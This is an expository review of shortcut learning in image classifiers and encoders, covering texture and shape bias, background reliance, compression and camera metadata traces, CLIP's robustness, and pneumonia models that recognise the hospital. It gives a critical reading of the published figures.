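One network can produce both an 80% retention without texture and a 78% preference for texture, though the two results seem contradictory. Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "elephant" by adding up evidence, with texture counting for 2 points and shape for 1. It will always label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", by 2 points to 1. If someone smooths the texture out of an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape still contributes its 1 point, so the answer is still "cat".

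A cue-conflict test measures which of two cues a network follows when they disagree, as on the incongruent images of Waterbirds. A removal test measures whether the remaining cues are enough to classify the image. If two cues are redundant, removing either lowers accuracy only slightly, even when the network gives them very different weights. Burgert and colleagues used removal tests, so their results can't refute a preference for texture, although the title of their paper denies one. The experiments that confine the texture to the object are better evidence on whether networks prefer texture.

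Removing the stronger cue can show whether a network learned the weaker one at all, which putting the two in conflict can't. Shah and colleagues' networks fell to chance accuracy without the digits because they had learned nothing from the photographs. The standard ResNet-50 has clearly learned something from both texture and shape.

The two groups also separate texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count the creases of elephant skin, or single bottles in a crowd of bottles, as texture. Burgert and colleagues would count some of that as local shape, and suggest that the networks in the older test were responding to it. If so, much of the dispute is about what to call patterns a few dozen pixels wide. Both groups agree that these networks rely less on the arrangement of the whole object than on its details.

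### Uneven removal and selected images

Comparing 80% with 28% assumes that the smoothing and the shuffling are about equally severe. Burgert and colleagues measured their effects on 800 images, at nearly the same settings. By their measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling therefore removed a larger share of the shape than smoothing did of the texture, so the gap between 80% and 28% overstates how much more the networks depend on local shape than on texture.

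Shuffling also creates straight edges where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew those edges onto images without moving anything.

| Network | Grid | Edges only | Shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| Modern ResNet-50 | 4 × 4 | 87% | 84% |
| Modern ResNet-50 | 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

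They are right that the edges don't explain the whole effect, but the edges do explain a lot of it for some networks. At 4 × 4, the modern ResNet-50 lost 13 points to the edges and only 3 more to the shuffling.

The choice of images is another difficulty. Burgert and colleagues took the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Photographs that a network classifies very confidently probably contain several clear cues, so removing one does little harm. The selection also favours the ResNet-50. The standard version classified 95% of the originals correctly, slightly more than the modern version or ConvNeXtV2, although it is less accurate than either on ImageNet as a whole. Geirhos and colleagues similarly kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

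Burgert and colleagues also tested the whole range of ImageNet classes. On average, the ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy when smoothing removed texture and 24% when shuffling removed local shape. The fall from 80% to 62% could come from including less typical images, the difficulty of telling 1,000 classes apart, or both. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing in 88% of the classes. It had unusually little effect on some classes with repeating patterns, including corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall.

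The scoring rule affects the comparison with people. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50's result without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, nearly the same as the human 76%. These figures are accuracies, not shares retained, although they also report the 28% and 65% as shares retained.

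### What newer models changed

Architecture alone does not explain the improvement in newer models. The modern ResNet-50 and the vision transformer have nearly the same profile, while EfficientNet, another fairly recent convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape. CLIP comes closest to people except on colour, where EfficientNet is slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues credit CLIP's training on captions, though it was also trained on far more images than most of the other models.

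Their list of training procedures suggests a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Many modern procedures use CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. When the pieces were 37 pixels wide, the eight listed networks trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy, while the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. Training on pasted rectangles may help networks cope with shuffled squares, regardless of how much they rely on object parts such as ears and wheels. Burgert and colleagues mention this kind of overlap between training and testing as a limitation. The control with drawn edges counts somewhat against this explanation, because the modern ResNet-50 tolerated an 8 × 8 grid of edges hardly better than the standard one.

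The change in texture is easier to accept, because pasting rectangles doesn't resemble the smoothing used to remove texture. Most of the newer networks kept around 90% of their accuracy without texture, compared with 80% for the standard ResNet-50.

### Natural, medical and aerial images

Burgert and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s on fifteen other datasets, five each from everyday photography, medicine and remote sensing (images taken from aircraft or satellites). The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape and lost little accuracy without texture or colour. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy without colour, the exception being the one for chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. The remote-sensing networks depended more on texture than the other two groups did, and also lost accuracy without colour.

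Part of this contrast comes from pretraining. In the main comparison, the networks for smaller collections of everyday photographs started from ImageNet weights, while the medical and remote-sensing networks started from random ones. Networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs were more sensitive to texture and colour than pretrained ones. Starting the remote-sensing networks from ImageNet weights reduced their performance losses when texture or colour was removed by up to 20%. But the overall differences between the fields remained.

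These results are hard to describe as shortcut learning. A stain's colour can be diagnostic in a tissue sample, and farmland seen from above consists largely of texture, so a good classifier should use these features. Some of the medical networks were also poor classifiers to begin with. The retinal-image network was right only 58% of the time, so the share of accuracy it retained is less informative. The comparison is better evidence that networks use the features that help classify their training data, and that no fixed ranking of shape, texture and colour applies to all networks.

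### Frequency shortcuts

A photograph can be described as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad patches of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They called these sets frequency shortcuts and found that most correspond to textures.

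Their search divides the range of frequencies into blocks, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures the network's error on images of a class that contain only those frequencies. It repeats this with many random choices, keeps the best ones, and divides them into smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies are left. A class counts as affected if the network still recognises more than a chosen share of its images.

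| Network | Classes above 10% | Above 50% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| Vision transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT (a transformer with convolutional layers) | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Whether frequency shortcuts are widespread in ImageNet therefore depends on the threshold. Many classes remain partly recognisable from very little of the image, but hardly any remain fully recognisable. When Wang and colleagues kept 22% of the frequencies, the ResNet-50 recognised more than half of the images in 782 classes. The pictures looked almost normal at that level, so this result is weak evidence about shortcuts.

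The strongest case is the class "window screen", where ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary photographs and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on a few frequencies. But the measure counts only images of that class, so the filter may instead be adding a fine mesh that makes the network label almost any picture "window screen". Running photographs of other classes through the same filter would distinguish the two explanations.

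Even a valid result would show only that the frequencies are sufficient, and the network could still be using the rest of the image. CCT had the most affected classes, but it was more accurate than the ResNet-50 on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images (57.7% against 48.9%). The two were about equally accurate on ordinary images.

The affected classes did better than the others on ordinary and damaged photographs, which mostly keep their textures, and worse on a collection of cartoons, paintings and toys, where the textures are missing or different. A shortcut would produce this pattern when its correlation breaks, but so would any model that makes sensible use of a distinctive texture, such as a zebra's. Wang and colleagues call frequency shortcuts an explicit cause of texture bias, but they didn't change what a network learned, so they can't show that the shortcuts cause the bias.

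### Backgrounds in ImageNet

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how informative ImageNet backgrounds are. The researchers grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images each. They removed the objects and trained networks on what was left. These networks classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. ImageNet backgrounds are therefore useful enough that a good classifier should give them some weight, but they are far less predictive than those in Waterbirds (95%).

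To measure how much weight networks give to backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The *background gap* is a network's accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus its accuracy with backgrounds from a random class. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for five networks pretrained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes in the test.

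Comparing two pasted versions is important because pasting itself lowers accuracy. The pretrained networks classified 91% to 97% of the original images correctly, but only 70% to 85% after the object was pasted onto a background from the right class. Cutting out the object and changing the particular scene lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points, more than changing the kind of background did. Researchers who compared originals directly with mismatched composites would wrongly attribute both losses to the kind of background.

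The same problem affects the paper's estimate that about 35% of images need their background to be classified correctly. Xiao and colleagues count an image if the network classifies the original correctly but fails when the object is pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself probably causes some of those failures.

In the experiment, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over many backgrounds. If each object were tried on 1,000 backgrounds, each with an independent 0.2% chance of misleading the network (invented figures), about 86% of objects would be misclassified at least once. The actual chances varied widely between backgrounds. A few insect backgrounds made a network answer "insect" for up to 52% of non-insect objects, which is much stronger evidence that the network depends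 on backgrounds.

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds. Among the five pretrained networks, the least accurate on ImageNet (67.9%) had the largest gap, 13.6 points, and the most accurate (80.0%) had a gap of 7.8 points. The relationship is loose, since a network with 77.6% accuracy had the smallest gap, 6.0 points.

The pretrained networks also scored only 12% to 21% on backgrounds alone, little better than guessing, while networks trained on the nine classes with the objects present scored 42% to 46%. Xiao and colleagues found no evidence for two possible explanations when they varied both factors in a preliminary test. The first was that the pretrained networks had learned 1,000 narrow classes, which backgrounds are less able to separate because a forest can't distinguish two breeds of dog. The second was that training on more images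 had reduced their use of backgrounds, as the compression theory would predict.

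## Correlations in web-scale training data and pretrained encoders

Many current vision models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images from web pages, far more than ImageNet contains. A correlation that comes from the world, or from how people take and publish photographs, remains in a collection of any size. More data could still help remove shortcuts, because a varied collection should contain more exceptions to any one correlation, such as seabirds on land. Under the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, a larger dataset also justifies more complex rules.

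### Encoders and captions

A *pretrained encoder* is a network trained on a large dataset that turns each new image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Images with similar content should have similar embeddings. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on the embeddings, so a flaw in one encoder can affect many classifiers. The simplest option is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the closest embeddings.

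CLIP trains one network to embed images and another to embed their captions. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the captions of other images. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a vulture", and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples. Captions take the place of labels during training, so a feature is predictive for CLIP if it helps to pick out the right caption.

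### Traces of cameras and compression

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 encoders pick up differences between images that people can hardly see. Some of these differences come from processing, such as the amount of JPEG compression, and others come from the camera, such as its make or aperture. Both kinds are *metadata*, facts about the image file that are separate from what the picture shows.

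Researchers saved ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings and trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from each image's embedding. With embeddings from vision-language models such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80%, compared with 17% for guessing. To test whether the camera could also be identified, they collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded the camera settings. People photograph different things with different cameras, so the researchers blacked out the central 95% of each picture to hide the subject. All the vision-language models still identified the manufacturer in over 20% of cases, and some in over 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

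These traces could also mislead a nearest-neighbour classifier. For some encoders, its accuracy changed considerably when JPEG settings were correlated with class, so that images of the correct class had one setting and images of all other classes had another. Accuracy fell only slightly when the settings varied at random.

Ramos and colleagues ran a similar test with 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the partner, but scored below 85% when those photographs came from the same type of camera as the given one.

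Vision-language models were the most sensitive to metadata, and self-supervised models, which learn without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, were the least sensitive. The alterations include strong changes to colour and sharpness, which could teach a network to ignore metadata. To test this, the researchers trained a CLIP-type model on about 15 million captioned images with and without these alterations. The alterations greatly reduced the traces of processing that the model encoded, but had a smaller, less consistent effect on traces of the camera. However, SigLIP, another vision-language model, encodes less about compression than CLIP does even though it was trained without heavy alterations. The researchers did not claim to have found the cause.

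### Does compression go with the class?

Much the same group proposed a cause the following year. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that encoders learn metadata because it correlates with labels and captions in the training data. They measured the association in ImageNet with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible:

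V = √( χ² / (n · (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images, k is the number of categories in the smaller set, and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the sets were unrelated. V between object classes and JPEG settings was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes.

Some of this correlation is noise, because with so many classes, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.028 in ImageNet-1k and 0.039 in ImageNet-21k. If Stojnić and colleagues used the standard formula, removing this contribution leaves about 0.04 and 0.05. The correlation is still stronger in the larger dataset, but it is very weak in both.

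To find out what such correlations do to an encoder, they use three kinds of score.

- *Metadata prediction* is the accuracy of a linear classifier that tries to recover a setting, such as the JPEG quality, from the embedding.
- *Semantic prediction* is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that names the object.
- *Distraction* is how much metadata can change the results. For processing, it is the gap between accuracy when the test image shares its setting with the correct class and accuracy when it shares its setting with all the wrong classes. For cameras, it is the gap between the two versions of the paired-photograph test.

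An encoder can score highly on metadata prediction and still show little distraction if its embeddings encode how an image was compressed but the similarity between embeddings depends mostly on the object.

Released models trained on ImageNet-21k had higher metadata prediction and distraction than models of the same four designs trained on ImageNet-1k. This fits the hypothesis, but the two groups also differ in the number of images, the number and fineness of the classes, and some details of training. Any of these could make a network respond more to fine detail. More data did not remove the sensitivity to metadata in these models.

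### Tying 22 compression settings to the classes

Stojnić and colleagues avoided those differences with a controlled experiment. They recompressed the ImageNet-1k training images with 22 settings, combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one setting to each class. A share p of the images received their class's setting, and the rest received a random one. V is then roughly equal to p (about 0.1 when p = 10%). They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of seven values of p.

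Metadata prediction and distraction both increased with p. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed at low p but fell at high p. Accuracy rose when the researchers compressed the test images in the same way as the training images, which confirms that the networks were using compression to choose the class. At p = 100%, the embeddings of two example classes were almost completely mixed and grouped by compression setting instead.

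Networks trained on stronger JPEG correlations also became better at identifying resizing, camera make and aperture, none of which the researchers had tied to the classes. The researchers found similar results when they tied resizing to class, and when they replaced the ResNet-50 with two vision transformers. Tying every image in a share of the classes to a fixed setting had a stronger effect than tying the same share of images in every class.

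The network trained at p = 0 could barely identify JPEG settings and did worse than one trained on ordinary ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet's natural correlations matter. But random recompression also shows the network every class at many quality levels, which would teach it to ignore compression even if ImageNet had no such correlations. The increase from p = 0 to p = 100% is better evidence because the overall mix of settings stays about the same.

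### A weak signal that is easy to read

The compression setting alone predicts the class poorly. With 22 settings and 1,000 classes, each setting is assigned to about 45 classes, so even at p = 100% a classifier given only the setting would be right about 2% of the time. The setting would still be useful alongside other features, since it provides about 4.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify the class. At p = 5%, close to the natural V in ImageNet-1k, it provides only about 0.03 bits.

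Yet compression is highly available. It slightly alters pixels across the whole image, so its pixel footprint is 100%. In all the ResNet-50s that Stojnić and colleagues examined, a linear classifier could already recover the JPEG setting accurately from the output of the second of five blocks of layers. In the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy peaked after the third block and then declined. In the network trained with strong correlations, it continued to increase. The correlation therefore affected whether the later layers kept the signal.

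This experiment varies predictivity and leaves availability roughly constant, whereas enlarging the circle in Hermann and colleagues' drawings changes availability and leaves predictivity constant. It shows that reliance grows with predictivity even for a feature that people can't see. It doesn't show that the networks relied on compression too much, because the optimal classifier would also use compression at p = 100%, and the researchers did not calculate how much.

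The compression theory suggests why a large dataset may not prevent shortcut learning. A cue that saves 0.03 bits per image saves about 38,000 bits over the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1k, and eleven times as much over ImageNet-21k. If the rule for reading the cue is short, more data makes a weak correlation more worthwhile to learn.

### Camera settings and captions

Captions also correlate with camera settings. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, still include the camera's record of its settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

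They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images. Each metadata label combined the camera's manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity.

| Subset | How they chose the images | V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | For each metadata label, only its 40 most frequent topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | For each metadata label, the same number from every topic | 0.166 |

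These values are not comparable with those for ImageNet because the metadata and topics differ. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method showed the most distraction on the stronger subset and usually the least on the weaker one. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern. A vision transformer and a ConvNeXt gave similar results for distraction.

Encoders trained on the subset with the weaker correlation were also the best at semantic prediction, and those trained on the subset with the stronger correlation were the worst. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut, but restricting each camera setting to 40 topics also changes the variety of pictures, and an encoder that is worse at recognising objects may be more easily distracted by any irrelevant cue. The ImageNet experiment is less affected by this problem because every network saw the same photographs. Subsets of 6.4 million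 images also don't show what happens at two billion, though the released CLIP models, which learned from hundreds of millions of images or more, were among the most sensitive in the earlier tests.

### Reducing the sensitivity

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies. The first randomly changes colours, converts images to greyscale and blurs them during training. The second adds a single linear layer to an already trained encoder. This layer is trained so that a classifier fails to predict the JPEG setting from its output, while the output stays close to the original embedding. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on standard ImageNet-1k. Random guessing would be correct for 16.7% of JPEG settings and 11.1% of camera makes.

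| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | Camera make identified | Object named correctly | JPEG distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Before mitigation, the distraction was small, at 2.7 percentage points in a test designed to make compression as misleading as possible. Both remedies reduced it but lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 1.7 points, so the paper's claim that mitigation does not sacrifice performance is slightly too strong for this network. On released encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, the added layer reduced sensitivity without worsening semantic prediction.

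Altering the training images also raised accuracy on a set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. This gain may have little to do with metadata, because training on greyscale images should help a network with drawings that lack colour. The added layer is a better test of metadata's effect because its training targets only JPEG settings. It improved accuracy on unusual images for many encoders, mainly those most sensitive to metadata, but sometimes reduced it for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

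A layer trained only to reduce sensitivity to JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type. Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, which reported that reducing one bias in a model made others worse. But the two results may concern different kinds of feature. Compression, resizing and camera type all affect fine detail, so a network can detect them with much the same filters, and reducing its sensitivity to one partly reduces its sensitivity to the others. A background and a watermark have less in common, so a network that can no longer use one could rely more on the other.

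### Generated images

Sensitivity to fine detail can also be useful. Other researchers had found that CLIP's embeddings help to separate photographs from AI-generated images, and Stojnić and colleagues suspected that metadata traces were part of the reason. They used their ResNet-50s as detectors, labelling each image according to its nearest neighbour. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% across 19 test sets, not far above guessing, and those trained with strong JPEG correlations did better. This supports a link between sensitivity to metadata traces and the ability to detect generated images, but the detectors were too weak to show how much of CLIP's success this link explains. Deployed detectors also fail when compression or resizing changes the traces they depend on.

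Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion and saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. No camera took these images and their compression didn't vary, so metadata should have had no correlation with the class. The network still identified 29.9% of JPEG settings and had a JPEG distraction of 2.0 points, not much less than the network trained on real photographs.

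The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to imitate the traces in its training data, along with their correlations, but they didn't measure this. Another possibility is that networks respond to fine detail unless training teaches them to ignore it, and pictures saved with identical settings wouldn't teach them that. Correlation clearly increases the sensitivity, as the 22 settings show, but the sensitivity may not require it.

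### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Web-scale models also use visible shortcuts. OpenAI's CLIP model classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water but 70.1% on land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. These gaps are smaller than those of networks trained on the Waterbirds dataset itself, but still substantial.

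Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from natural photographs instead of composites. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent pictures of each animal from iNaturalist, a wildlife-observation website, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on 400 million LAION images) and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. The dataset has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

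For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. The table compares selected models, each choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the error rate in the hard group divided by that in the easy group.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
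|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 18 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 11 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15 | 1.8 |
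| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 8 | 1.7 |

Training ViT-L/14 on five times as much data from the same source reduced the drop by less than two points. Careful filtering helped more, although the filtered collection was smaller than the largest unfiltered one. Larger models also had smaller drops. Wang and colleagues conclude that model size and data quality improve robustness but that more data alone does not.

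The improvement looks less specific to backgrounds when measured by the ratio of errors between the two groups. Across all the CLIP models tested, the hard group had 1.5 to 2.1 times as many errors as the easy group. This ratio didn't fall as models grew, because larger models made fewer errors on both groups in roughly equal proportion. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold after adjusting for overall accuracy, so whether the improvement is specific to backgrounds depends partly on how one adjusts.

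Their claim that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP is weaker. They selected the animals and backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, which biases the comparison against CLIP. Even so, a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on two billion images had almost exactly the same two accuracies as an ImageNet ResNet-50. *From What to How* (2025) concluded the opposite, that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers. Its test images included 50 known artifacts from a study of ImageNet, which may have favoured CLIP because a model tends to look robust on failures found in a different model. Both studies found that larger CLIP models perform better.

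Another drawback of natural photographs is that an object in an unusual place, such as a vulture in a tree, may also be partly hidden or badly lit. All the ImageNet models also did worse on the hard groups, which may be due to poor visibility, reliance on the background, or both. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) addresses this problem by generating several backgrounds, such as water, snow, forest and desert, for images from 33 classes, so the background can vary while the object stays the same.

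Wang and colleagues also tested two language models that take images as input, giving them only 20 possible answers per picture. MiniGPT4 scored 48.0% on the easy groups and 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% and 30.1%. These drops of 8 and 10 points are small partly because both models also did badly on the easy photographs. Both models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current multimodal models.

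A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which CLIP's training method should produce this failure. It assumes a linear encoder, one object feature, and one background feature that almost always goes with the caption. The background also has a larger mean and a smaller variance than the object, which makes it more predictive in training, so an optimal classifier would rely on it too. The theorem shows that matching images to captions gives no special protection against a strong correlation, but it doesn't cover shortcuts in the narrower sense, where the background is the less predictive feature.

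### Logos, people and image resizing

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for visible features that lead an encoder to represent two images as similar. Their method traces the similarity of two embeddings back to pairs of regions in the images. For two images of garbage trucks, the similarity of CLIP's embeddings came partly from a text logo in the corner of both. In photographs of fish, CLIP and two self-supervised encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish.

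They measured the consequences by training linear classifiers to separate 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then added a logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only the pictures that included people and rebalanced the classes. All the encoders were ResNet-50s.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
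| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo noticeably affected only CLIP. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, which is strong evidence that reading the logo caused the loss. The fish results are less clear because pictures with people in them may be harder to classify. The encoder trained on labels also lost 2 points on those pictures, so perhaps 5 or 6 of the 7.5 points that Barlow Twins lost reflect a weakness specific to Barlow Twins.

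Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these failures arise less from the data than from the learning method, whereas Stojnić and colleagues blame correlations in the data. These explanations overlap, because the method determines what the encoder has to predict and therefore which features are predictive. Text in an image often helps CLIP find the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins must match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both. These features are useful for pretraining and become shortcuts only when someone uses the encoder to identify trucks or fish.

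The paper's medical example mixes the two causes. The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but for one of the two image sources it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 10 of only 25 X-rays (40%) from patients without it. The other source contained no COVID-19 cases, so recognising an image's source also helped the classifier on its own training data.

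Image processing can matter without any such correlation, as an example from factory inspection shows. A simple detector flags a product as defective if its picture differs from pictures of sound products. Across five product categories, it missed 4% of defects, but it missed 26% after Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better resizing method that smooths fine detail. The miss rate rose because the detector's measure of difference included fine-grained noise. Blurring the images first largely restored its performance. The switch simulated deployment, but a routine software update could make the same change.

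### Fine-tuning on smaller datasets

Even a robust encoder can learn shortcuts when developers *fine-tune* it, that is, train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown on a particular background colour 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own training method made the model no more robust to a change of background colours than ordinary training on labels did, even when the captions named those colours.

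In *RaVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) assembled 654 fine-tuned vision-language models with planted correlations, such as a red rectangle that usually appeared with one digit or item of clothing. To find the planted feature, their method cuts images into regions, groups similar regions, and checks which groups go with mistakes. On average, 62% of its ten highest-ranked results were correct, rising to 91% in the 168 cases with the strongest correlations. The closest alternative was a random ranking, at 21%, so the paper's headline figure of a 191% improvement is less impressive than it sounds. A training method that uses the regions to counter the correlation raised worst-group accuracy by up to 8.2%.

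The models in this collection had already learned the planted correlations, so they can't show how often fine-tuning creates a shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests this more directly with photographs from CounterAnimal. In its training images, two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, each appear on only one kind of background, and the test images include the reverse combinations. Animal and background are equally predictive in training, so which one the classifier uses depends on how available the encoder makes each.

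## Medical imaging classifiers in hospitals and clinics

Developers of medical classifiers often take a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on images from a few hospitals. Those hospitals differ in their patients, scanners, image processing and labels, so a network can predict a diagnosis partly by recognising where an image came from. Three of the four best-known cases of shortcut learning in medicine concern research models, and the fourth concerns a product approved for sale in Europe.

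### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They trained research models on images from the first two and kept Indiana for testing. This *cross-hospital comparison* compares a model's accuracy on new images from the training hospitals with its accuracy at a hospital not used in training. The table gives each model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

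| Test images | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

The model's AUC of 0.931, usually cited alongside its fall to 0.815 at a new hospital, is a poor measure of how well it detected pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore has an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

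The published results allow a rough estimate of how much the model gained in this way. In about three quarters of the pairs of sick and healthy patients in the pooled test set, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. To reach an overall AUC of 0.931, the model must have ranked about 98% or more of those pairs correctly, compared with about 79% of the pairs in which both patients came from the same hospital.

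The model's AUC in Indiana was higher than its AUC within either training hospital, and higher than that of either model trained on a single hospital, though these figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. So the model did not get worse at finding pneumonia when tested in Indiana. Its AUC fell from 0.931 because it could no longer benefit from telling two hospitals apart. A buyer who had relied on the 0.931 figure would still have been badly misled about the model's performance at a new hospital.

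### Changing how well the hospital predicts pneumonia

Zech and colleagues then built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The second column below shows how well the hospital alone would predict pneumonia if each hospital's pneumonia rate were the same in the test images as in the cohort.

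| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Training hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

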